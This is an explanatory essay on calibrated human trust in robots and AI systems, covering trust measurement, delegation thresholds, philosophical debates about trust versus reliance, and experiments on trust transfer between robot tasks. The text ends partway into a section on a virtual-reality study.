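# Calibrated Trust in Robots and AI: Does Human Trust Follow Reliability or Task Similarity?

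## What trust in a machine means and how its accuracy is measured

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In the 1980s, researchers in this field began asking when operators should leave automatic controllers running and when they should step in. The same question now applies to household robots, driver assistance and AI models, because people who cannot inspect how a machine works still have to decide when to depend on it.

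Suppose a household robot succeeds at 95% of its navigation tasks, such as crossing the hall to its charger, and 55% of its grasping tasks, such as lifting a glass off the table. Its owner expects it to succeed 75% of the time at either. If the robot does equal numbers of both, her expectation matches its overall success rate but is 20 points too low for navigation and 20 points too high for grasping. The overall match also depends on the mix of tasks. If four in five tasks were grasping, the robot's overall success rate would be 63% and her expectation would be 12 points too high, even though the robot was just as reliable at each type of task as before.

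### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work starts from, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Accuracy concerns one part of that attitude, the person's expectation of how likely the machine is to do a given task. A person over-trusts the machine when this expectation is higher than the machine's reliability on the task, and under-trusts it when the expectation is lower.

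Reliance is what the person does. The owner may trust the robot at 75% and still carry the glass herself because she almost never drops one, or she may let the robot try because her hands are full. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas et al., 2026) describes a classic model in which people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. What counts as reliance also depends on the machine. With the conditionally automated cars in *How Can I Trust You?*, it means keeping the system switched on and watching the road less.

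In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

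The owner's flat 75% estimate can produce either error. If she hands over any task she thinks the robot will manage at least 70% of the time, she hands over the glasses, and the robot fails with 45% of them. If she requires 80%, she hands over nothing, and gives up a navigator that would have failed on 5% of trips. Which error she makes depends on her threshold, which presumably depends on how much a broken glass matters to her.

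### Where the expectation comes from, and what it is about

Some of that 75% may predate any experience with the robot. Psychologists use the term "propensity to trust" for a person's general readiness to trust. Kohn and colleagues (2021) report in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, an inventory of trust measures, that its influence fades as people gain experience. Researchers measure trust more than once to separate this initial trust from what people learn through use. In the experiments of *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, participants rated their trust in an industrial robot before working with it, after an error-free block, after a block containing an error, and after a final error-free block.

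People don't always learn from experience how much to trust a machine. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people supervise a simulated industrial process and found that their trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the system's overall performance. Lee and See also describe a closed loop in which people mostly learn about automation by relying on it, so someone who starts out distrustful may never collect the evidence that would change her mind. An owner who never lets the robot handle a glass won't find out whether it fails at 45% of grasps or at 5%.

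In an influential account from management research, trust between people rests on ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See's counterparts for machines are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Whether purpose makes sense as a basis for trusting a robot is disputed. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a sociologist's argument that people only rely on robots and do not trust them. On this view, a robot can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm.

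That objection is reasonable when people talk about a robot's loyalty, but it doesn't apply to the 75%, which is a forecast about glasses and hallways. However, the distinction between skill and aims matters for measurement. An owner can be sure that the robot will find its charger and still distrust what the manufacturer does with the map of her home. If a researcher asks how much she trusts "the robot", her answer may combine both judgments.

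### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits capability. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. On a graph of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with over-trust above it and under-trust (which they call "distrust") below. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person has separate expectations for separate functions or modes, and with high temporal specificity, their trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

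The owner's trust is perfectly calibrated for the robot as a whole, assuming an equal mix of tasks. But it has no resolution, because she trusts the robot equally on tasks whose reliability differs by 40 points. It also lacks functional specificity, because she has one trust figure for the entire machine. If the robot grasped worse whenever low sun hit its camera, she would need to lower her trust in the late afternoon and raise it again after dark for it to have temporal specificity.

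Trust can have one of these properties without another. If she trusted the robot at 55% for navigation and 15% for grasping, her resolution would be excellent, because the 40-point gap would match the real difference in reliability, but she would still under-trust the robot by 40 points on each function. If she trusted it at 76% for navigation and 74% for grasping, she would have separate expectations for the two functions but almost no resolution.

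People can trust one part of a system and distrust another, at least in a control room. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Lee and See conclude that operators' trust can be specific to particular controllers, and that how specific it is depends on the information operators see and on their goals. It is less clear how this applies to the robot, because its wheels and gripper may work independently but share one body and one name. If the owner sees them as a single component, Muir and Moray's result suggests that a dropped glass will also make the owner trust the robot somewhat less to drive down the hallway.

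### Ways of measuring trust

Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in use: sixteen kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behaviour, and a handful of physiological signals. The most common was a scale that a study's own researchers had made up, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system.

One of the more established measures of trust is a questionnaire derived from Bonnie Muir's work. In the version in *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), participants supervised a robot for ten rounds and answered four questions after each one, on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated how predictable the robot was, how much they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with "similar situations in the future", and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the four ratings and divided by ten, so an owner who answered 8, 7, 7 and 8 would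 score 0.75. Although the score looks like a probability, the questions don't define an 8 as eight successes in ten. The question about faith also leaves respondents to decide which situations are similar, a judgment that the robot's owner gets wrong.

Some trust scales tie each answer to a percentage range. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) defined "agree" for participants as 61–80% of the time and "strongly agree" as 81–100%, so that an answer to "the robot is reliable" could be compared with a success rate. Other scales ask about one task at a time. Soh and colleagues used this approach in their robot experiments, alongside a general trust score.

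Researchers also measure trust through behaviour, by counting how often people delegate a task, take control back, or check the machine's work. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign of trust, because the person gives up control of something she could have done herself, and they treat take-overs and checking as signs of distrust. These behaviours also depend on factors other than trust. Busy people may rely on a machine by default, and people rely on themselves more when the risk is high. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that two people can make the same choice when only one of them thinks the machine is trustworthy, so researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which one does.

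Behavioural measures also do not reliably agree with one another. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* reports that changes in where drivers looked, how well they detected events and how fast they reacted were nearly uncorrelated (0.14 at most).

Measures of trust based on money have similar problems. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants chose how many of 100 points to send to an AI, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. They knew the AI would try to maximise its own points, so the amount they sent reflects their beliefs about its aims more than about its competence. Willingness to pay depends both on how likely people think success is and on how much they want the job done. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), it was generally modest and varied between areas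 of life. Direct trust ratings in that survey were more clearly related to preferences for automation. Higher trust was associated with about three times the odds of choosing a more automated option.

### Why one overall rating cannot show whether trust is accurate

If the owner is asked how often her robot is reliable, she will tick 61–80%, which is correct for an equal mix of navigation and grasping. An owner who correctly trusted the robot at 95% for navigation and 55% for grasping would tick the same box, so no analysis of the answer can show which owner is right about each task. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had not measured the system's performance, so it asked people whether their trust was well matched to the system. That question does not separate the two owners either, because the first could sincerely say yes without being right about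 each task.

It is even harder to judge whether trust is accurate when there is no success rate to compare the rating with. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about police facial recognition or biometric payment, and used the answers to work out cut-offs for a trust questionnaire. They suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of over-trust. Neither suggestion is based on how often the systems work. The robot's owner, who mostly trusts it, would fall within the recommended range even though the owner's trust is off by 20 points on each task.

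Many experiments do vary reliability, but their comparisons can still miss miscalibrated trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies and found that the most common test was whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Suppose the robot is 95% reliable at navigating and 55% reliable at grasping. People who watch it navigate trust it at 80%, and people who watch it grasp trust it at 70%. These results pass the test because trust is higher where the robot is more reliable, even though the first group's trust is 15 points too low and the second's is 15 points too high. Correlations have a similar weakness, since trust can correlate perfectly with reliability but rise far too little.

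Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or pass them to an automated aid, and the researchers calculated how many images a well-calibrated person would pass on. This provides a real standard for comparison, but Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may delegate more images just to save effort.

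Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined the measures used in 22 studies of people who received advice from an AI. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, because someone may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. How often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, does not show this either unless the researcher also knows when the AI was right.

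The studies measure reliance in three ways. Ten compare the person's final decision with the AI's advice, and count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten also use the person's own first answer, which shows whether the advice changed it. If she starts out wrong in twenty cases where the AI is right, and switches in fifteen, her "relative AI reliance" is 75%. If she starts out right in ten cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in four, her "relative self-reliance" is 40%. The remaining two studies measure whether the AI's influence made people's decisions better or worse.

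These counts are more informative than a trust rating, but they measure reliance rather than trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. (Some also require that the machine's trustworthiness cause the trust, and call such trust warranted.) If an owner correctly estimates that her robot navigates successfully 95% of the time and always lets it drive, she will accept about five failures in a hundred attempts. Case-by-case scoring counts each failure as over-reliance, even though her trust was accurate and letting the robot drive may well have been sensible.

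Testing calibration requires a person's expectation of how well a machine will do a particular task and the machine's success rate on the same task. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, in which 418 people in the UK each judged an AI's assessments of fifteen skin lesions. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared those ratings with the AI's performance on the set of cases each person saw. Calibration did not improve steadily over the fifteen cases. Participants also hardly distinguished between the three ratings, which gives some support to treating trust in a single output as an expectation of success, at least among lay people.

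The success rate must also be specific to the task. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for comparing users' trust with an AI system's trustworthiness during use, makes this point about benchmark scores. Each score is a single number for general capability, but the user needs to know about the task at hand. In the testbed's logs, every session began in "under-trust" before the user and the system had exchanged a word, purely because the measures of trust and trustworthiness covered different things. The household robot would create the opposite illusion if its maker printed "75% reliable" on the box, because the owner's trust would match the label exactly and so appear calibrated.

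## Should trust match reliability? The argument and its critics

The main argument for calibrated trust is that misjudging a machine's reliability leads to misuse or disuse. How much this matters depends on the stakes, and some misjudgments are harmless.

### The delegation threshold

Suppose a robot's owner gains b if the robot succeeds at a task and loses c if it fails, compared with leaving the task undone. If the robot succeeds with probability p, handing over the task gains her pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c), the delegation threshold. If b is 1 and c is 9, the threshold is 90%.

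An owner who trusts the robot at 92% will hand over the task. If the robot actually succeeds 80% of the time, she loses 1.0 per task on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9). An owner who trusts the robot at 85% will not hand it over. If the robot would have succeeded 95% of the time, she misses an average gain of 0.5 per task (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9).

An error in trust does no harm if trust and reliability are on the same side of the threshold for handing over a task. The household robot's owner, for example, trusts it at 75% for both navigation (95% reliable) and grasping (55%). With a threshold of 90%, her over-trust in its grasping is harmless because she wouldn't let it handle the glasses anyway, but her under-trust in its navigation loses her 0.5 on every trip. If the glasses were plastic and a failure lost only as much as a success gained, the threshold would be 50%. She would then be right to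 hand over both tasks, even though her trust in each would still be off by 20 points.

When the stakes vary, people need to know more than which side of a single threshold a machine is on, because the threshold changes with the stakes. The same owner may ask the robot to carry a plastic cup in the morning and an heirloom in the evening. Suppose b and c always add up to 10, and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Then trust of t in a machine with reliability r reduces the average payoff by 5(t − r)² per task, compared with trust that matches reliability. Trusting an 80% reliable robot at 92% reduces it by 0.072, and halving the error to 6 points cuts the loss to a quarter of that. So someone who faces varied stakes has a reason to want an accurate estimate, and especially to avoid large errors.

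The threshold also depends on what the person would do otherwise. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Compared with declining, booking gains $1.00 if the flight is on time and loses $1.80 if it is late, so booking is the better choice when the chance of an on-time flight is above about 64%. If the robot's owner could carry the glass herself at a net value of 0.5, her threshold would rise from 90% to 95%, and she would be right to refuse a robot that she knows succeeds 94% of the time.

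### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

The same reasoning applies when a person has to choose between her own answer and an AI's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define her reliance level as how often she takes the AI's answer when the two disagree. They compare her payoff with that of an ideally rational person who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into "reliance loss", from following the AI too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss", from following it on the wrong occasions.

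Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions. The AI is right on six, the person is right on four, and the questions contain enough clues to tell who is right on each. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI six times and get all ten right. The person follows it seven times. Even if she chose those seven perfectly, she would get only nine right, so her reliance loss is one question. If she actually gets five right, her discrimination loss is four questions.

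Guo and colleagues found a pattern like this when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this explained little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In Lee and See's terms, the participants mainly lacked resolution. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell where the AI will fail, rather than raise or lower their general trust in it.

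The size of that loss is uncertain. The main analysis used a generous benchmark, which assumes a rational person could have known the outcome of each recorded case from its details. A coarser benchmark that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions. Discrimination loss can also arise when people misjudge their own accuracy, and the framework does not separate this from misjudging the AI.

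In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, an AI was consistently better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally by also consulting the human answers. Raees and Papangelis say that accepting everything an accurate system suggests is not appropriate reliance, even if it improves performance, because the person is merely complying. The decision argument implies instead that a person who cannot tell good advice from bad should take all of it if it is better on average than her own judgment.

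### Trust that is right by luck

Suppose two owners each expect their robot to grasp objects successfully 80% of the time, and both robots do. Both owners are perfectly calibrated, but the first bases her trust on having watched her robot lift several hundred glasses, while the second bases it on liking the app. If the rubber on the grippers wears down and reliability falls to 60%, the first owner will probably lower her trust, but the second probably won't, because the app hasn't changed.

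Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the machine can do would change the trust. Trust caused by a polished interface is their example of unwarranted trust. Users who judge by the interface may often be right, because a developer with a large budget may produce both a good interface and a good model. Their trust is still unwarranted, because they would still trust the machine if someone broke the model and left the interface alone.

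This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, then handicap the system, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. According to Jacovi and Miller, the size of the change indicates how far the trust was warranted. Like other comparisons between more and less reliable systems, the experiment wouldn't show whether trust was at the right level. Someone whose trust was always 20 points too high could pass it and still hand over tasks to a machine that she should have stopped using. People need an accurate level of trust to make the right decision today, and the causal link matters for later decisions, when the machine may be better or worse.

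Jacovi and Miller describe two ways people can acquire warranted trust in a machine. They may see how it reaches its answers and find that this fits their idea of sound reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or they may see evidence of its performance, like a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. Such evidence warrants trust only if the test cases resemble the cases that will matter later, conditions don't shift much, and the score measures what the user cares about.

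This standard is demanding for an owner who has watched her robot lift mugs and wonders whether to trust it with wine glasses. Her trust in its handling of mugs is warranted, but trusting it with wine glasses is warranted only if what she saw reflects an ability that both tasks require. Otherwise she may be right only by luck, like the owner who likes the app.

Jacovi and Miller also argue that trust always concerns a specific thing the machine is supposed to do, which they call a contract. They imagine a model that makes yes-or-no predictions and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that the model is more accurate on some kinds of cases than others. In credit scoring, for instance, it might do better for certain groups of applicants. The model's overall accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer now has a reason to use it for those applicants and ignore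 it for the rest.

### Changing the person, the machine or the rule

Most research on calibration is about changing people's beliefs to match the machine. Developers could also change the machine so that it succeeds where people expect it to. Vafa and colleagues have proposed judging language models by how well people can predict them. A household or hospital could instead test the machine, list the tasks it may do, and leave everyone's beliefs as they are.

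These approaches can have very different results. Suppose a robot's owner gains 3 when it succeeds and loses 7 when it fails, so her threshold is 70%. She trusts it at 75% for everything, so she hands over both navigation and grasping. She gains 2.5 per navigation task and loses 1.5 per grasping task, which averages 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each. If she learned the true success rates, she would hand over only navigation, and her average would rise to 1.25. She would also average 1.25 if she followed a written rule that the robot may drive but not grasp. If the manufacturer instead redesigned the robot to succeed 75% of the time at both tasks, her trust would be perfectly calibrated, but her average would still be 0.5.

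Redesign makes more sense when people's expectations are hard to correct. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, describe image classifiers that make mistakes no ordinary person would make. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked unchanged, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if a change that people don't notice, or consider irrelevant, leads to an answer that would strike them as radically wrong. They trace such errors to a difference in how people and machines judge similarity. A person who misidentifies an elephant might say "hippopotamus", but a classifier's second-best answer may be something people would never associate with an elephant.

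Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a remedy based on a suggestion by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Experts would agree on a measure of how far a wrong answer is from the truth, based on human judgments of similarity, and nobody would deploy a model whose answers strayed beyond a set distance. But they argue that no finite amount of testing can prove that a model will stay within the limit, and that the rule would almost certainly exclude some accurate models with strange errors in favour of less accurate models with familiar ones.

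Rathkopf and Heinrichs also deny, because of strange errors, that a success rate can settle how much weight a machine's judgment deserves. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI that is right in 990. The AI makes fewer errors, but they might be worse. If a correct judgment scores 1 and each of the oncologist's errors scores −9, the AI remains the better choice until its errors score below −49 each. So the threshold argument still works when errors differ in severity, provided that someone can estimate how bad they will be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that anyone can make that estimate for strange errors before they happen.

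Written rules avoid the need to change what people believe, but they cover only tasks that someone has tested. When the owner asks the robot to do a new task, she has to judge which tested task the new one resembles.

### Decisions without a right answer

So far, both the task and what counts as success have been clear. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol argue that many decisions lack this clarity. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was accurate, but that does not tell us whether taking the path was a good decision.

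They argue that calibration requires three things the hiker lacks. First, someone has to know the correct answer, which is possible for the length of a path but not for most of what matters in the storm. Second, the standard for judging the tool has to stay the same, but an AI can change its user's goals and preferences, which changes the standard. Third, the decision has to be fixed in advance, with all the options and consequences listed. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced walker. A study that records only whether people accept a recommendation leaves those choices out.

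Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person knows the possible outcomes and either knows their probabilities or could find them out. In a large world, she may not know what could happen or even what she wants. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of the theory of expected utility, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to using it as a general standard for decisions made with AI.

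Their example shows that a good decision takes more than accurate trust, but not that accurate trust is unimportant. The hiker needed to know how often the tool gets distances right, and also that distance was the wrong thing to ask about. If the tool had been wrong about distances as well, the hiker would have been worse off. The objection is stronger when nobody can say what success would be. If a woman asks an AI whether to leave her marriage, there may be no success rate for her trust to match, and the problem gets worse if the conversation changes what she wants from it.

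Hullman and colleagues also think researchers often call decisions bad without good grounds, but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that researchers can fault people's decisions only if the study gave participants enough information to work out the best one. Researchers should also judge decisions against that best one, not by how things turned out. If the forecast justified bringing an umbrella, bringing one was a good decision even if the day stayed dry. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one experimental condition.

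Their flight example shows how this can happen. In one version, participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but they don't learn how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure means. If they then follow bad advice, the researchers may report over-reliance, but even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out when to follow the advice. Hullman and colleagues also distinguish errors in forming a belief from errors in acting on it. A participant's trust may be inaccurate because she has poor prior information, misreads the display or updates her beliefs incorrectly. She may also judge the AI's reliability correctly and then book the wrong flight, an error that telling her more about the AI's accuracy would not fix.

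Benk and Sokol reply that both of these decision-theoretic approaches work only once someone has defined the problem. They argue that requiring researchers to adopt this standard before criticising anyone's decisions excludes the situations of most interest. Hullman and colleagues do allow for research that only describes how people handle an open-ended problem, and for other standards of good decision-making if researchers defend them with equal rigour. This demand seems reasonable, because a researcher who says that people trusted an AI too much should be able to say how much trust would have been right. Where that is impossible, the researcher can still report what people did and how they decided.

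### Reliance without trust

Some philosophers reject the question because, in their view, nobody can trust a machine. The sociologist's argument that a robot can disappoint its owner but not betray her has a well-known precedent in Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock (cited in Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026, *Honesty and Its Limits*). If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed their trust. They relied on Kant without trusting him, and on this view people can rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope but cannot trust it.

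*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you are counting on them to do. The affective account adds that you expect them to act out of goodwill towards you. The normative account adds that they ought to do it and are responsible if they don't. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the rational account, because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, and that this account describes reliance rather than trust. In one of Ryan's examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can predict his behaviour without trusting him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that medical AI systems "can be relied upon" but cannot be trusted.

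Other philosophers have argued that some form of trust in machines is possible. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people can have a kind of "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social others. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, and that it may deceive people about what the machines can do. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue that people trust whole networks that include both humans and software, such as an eBay auction. Ryan answers that users trust the company and its staff, and merely rely on the website.

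Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that something can be trustworthy without being a person. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts have obligations because their functions set norms for them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments in the relevant sense. Jacovi and Miller agree that AI has no real intentions, but people attribute intentions to it anyway, so "reliance" doesn't seem to them to capture the relationship.

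Thi Nguyen offers an account of trust designed for objects. On this view, to trust something is to stop questioning it, as when a climber forgets about the rope and concentrates on moving. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that this avoids treating machines as people, but they think it would be dangerous for anyone who deploys or regulates AI to stop questioning it. Trust in Nguyen's sense also differs from expecting success, since a climber might think a rope is very likely to hold and still check it before every climb.

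As with the sociologist's objection, little of this affects decisions about delegation, which require only what Ryan calls rational trust. The philosophers' distinction even supports calibration. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but needn't agree on whether to trust them. A friend may reasonably trust someone with a poor record, perhaps to give them another chance. But a robot's owner has no such reason to expect more of its gripper than the evidence supports.

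Ryan's concern about responsibility still applies when the terms change. If people call an AI system trustworthy, its makers may find it easier to blame the machine for a failure. The term "over-trust" can also shift blame to the user. When the robot drops a wine glass, its owner may have expected too much of it. But if the manufacturer advertised it with a film of a robot setting a table, the manufacturer gave her that expectation and should bear some of the responsibility.

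### Machines that change

Even when a task is well defined and its success rate is clear, that rate can change. Suppose an owner's robot has completed 95 of its last 100 trips, and then the manufacturer updates its software and its true success rate falls to 85%. With a threshold of 90%, she should stop using it for navigation. But her record describes the old software, and new failures accumulate slowly. If each trip succeeds or fails independently, she has about an 18% chance of seeing no more than one failure in the next twenty trips, and one failure is what she would have expected before the update. While she keeps using the robot, she loses an average of 0.5 per trip.

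This makes calibration harder, but her trust should still match how the new software performs, because her losses now depend on it. An update should also make her less certain of her estimate, even before she has seen a failure. Jacovi and Miller quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. After every upgrade, his trust in many of the program's functions becomes "tentative and skeptical". That seems sensible, since the upgrade might have improved some functions and broken others, and he can't tell which from his experience with the old version.

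## Experiments that show a robot doing one task and ask about another

An owner who has watched her robot lift mugs has to guess how well it will handle wine glasses. Researchers study this by asking people how much they trust a robot to do one task, showing them the robot doing a different task, and then asking again. If watching the robot changes their answer, trust has transferred between the tasks. The main experiment of this kind found that trust transfers mostly between tasks that people consider similar. Later studies in virtual reality found little transfer when the robot moved to a new setting.

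### Household chores and driving manoeuvres

For *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) recruited 32 people through online advertising and flyers on a university campus. In the household part, participants watched a Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, work in a laboratory set up like a studio apartment. In the driving part, they wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car.

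Each part had twelve tasks. For the household robot, six were picking up and placing an object (a bottle of soda, a plastic cup, a can of chips, an apple, a glass cup or a lemon) and six were trips, such as going to the door or following a person. The car had six parking tasks and six traffic situations, such as merging into a lane with or without other cars. Participants first sorted the twelve tasks evenly into four groups, by category and by whether they seemed easy or difficult. The experiment therefore used participants' own views of which tasks were alike, and these views varied little from person to person.

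Suppose the researchers assigned a participant to watch a robot attempt easy pick-and-place tasks. Before watching, she rated from 1 to 7 how much she trusted the robot to do three other tasks. One was in the same category and equally easy, such as picking up the can of chips. Another was in the same category but harder, such as picking up the lemon. The third was equally easy but in the other category, such as driving to the door. She then watched the robot either succeed with two easy objects or fail with both. Afterwards she rated how much she trusted it to do the tasks she had watched, and rated her trust in it for the other three tasks again.

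The researchers scripted every success and failure. They kept the failures mild so people wouldn't lose all trust in the robot. The gripper missed the object, or the robot drove to the wrong place. The car stopped short of its parking space, or ran off the road and halted.

### Similar tasks and harder tasks

After the demonstrations, Soh and colleagues compared how much each person trusted the robot to do the task she had watched with how much she trusted it to do tasks she hadn't. For household tasks, the two ratings differed by an average of 0.28 points when the tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points when they were in different categories. The driving study also found a significant difference in the same direction.

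People may have trusted the robot equally with bottles and cans from the start, so these gaps do not show that the demonstrations had any effect. The changes in each rating are better evidence. In both parts of the study, trust in an unseen task changed more if the task was in the same category as the demonstrations. One participant trusted the robot with the can of chips because the can was shaped like the soda bottle. Another distrusted the robot with a new task because it was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

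Trust also changed somewhat for tasks in the other category. Soh and colleagues take this as a sign that some trust transfers even there, but this is less certain. They measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so someone whose rating moved from 4 to 5 for no particular reason would count as having changed by a point. No group rated the tasks twice without seeing the robot in between, so it is hard to say how much of the change the demonstrations caused.

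Difficulty also seemed to matter. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust transfers more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Among people who saw the car succeed, trust in the unseen task differed from trust in the observed one by 1.25 points if the unseen task was easier, and by 2.43 points if it was harder. For household tasks, the preprint gives 2.0 points for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, but these two numbers are probably swapped, because they contradict the preprint's conclusion and the caption of its graph.

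However, the same pattern could appear without any transfer of trust between tasks. Suppose a woman trusts the car at 6 to merge on an empty road and at 4 to merge in traffic. If she watches it merge in traffic, her trust in that might rise to 7 while her trust in the easier merge stays at 6, a gap of one point. If she watches the easier merge instead, her trust in that might rise to 7 while her trust in the harder one stays at 4, a gap of three points. The comparison is also small, since only about sixteen people in each part of the study saw the robot succeed. It is plausible that people reason from hard tasks to easier ones, but changes in the ratings would have been a better test than gaps between them.

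The pattern seemed to reverse for people who saw the robot fail, with distrust spreading more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. At least one participant reasoned this way, doubting that a robot that had failed to get around a stationary object could follow a moving one.

Participants also completed Muir's questionnaire, which measures trust in the robot as a whole. The scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in unseen tasks that matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. So a person's overall rating may mostly reflect the kind of task they have just watched.

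The researchers never measured how often the Fetch could pick up a lemon or find the door, so the results don't show that anyone's trust was wrong. If a robot that can grip a bottle can nearly always grip a can, people are right to trust it about equally with both. If its camera has trouble with transparent objects, someone who has seen it lift a plastic cup may trust it too much with a glass one. Participants would have given the same ratings in either case. The study shows that trust follows perceived similarity, but not whether the robot's reliability follows it too.

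The procedure may also have made the pattern stronger than it would be in a home. Participants sorted the tasks by category and difficulty shortly before rating them, which may have encouraged them to rate tasks in the same group similarly. They saw only two demonstrations, and they faced no consequences if the robot failed.

### Moving the robot from a spaceship to a warehouse

Soh later wrote on the website of the research group CLeAR NUS that it was an open question whether trust transfers when the environment changes substantially. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) tested this in virtual reality in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, and expected trust to transfer.

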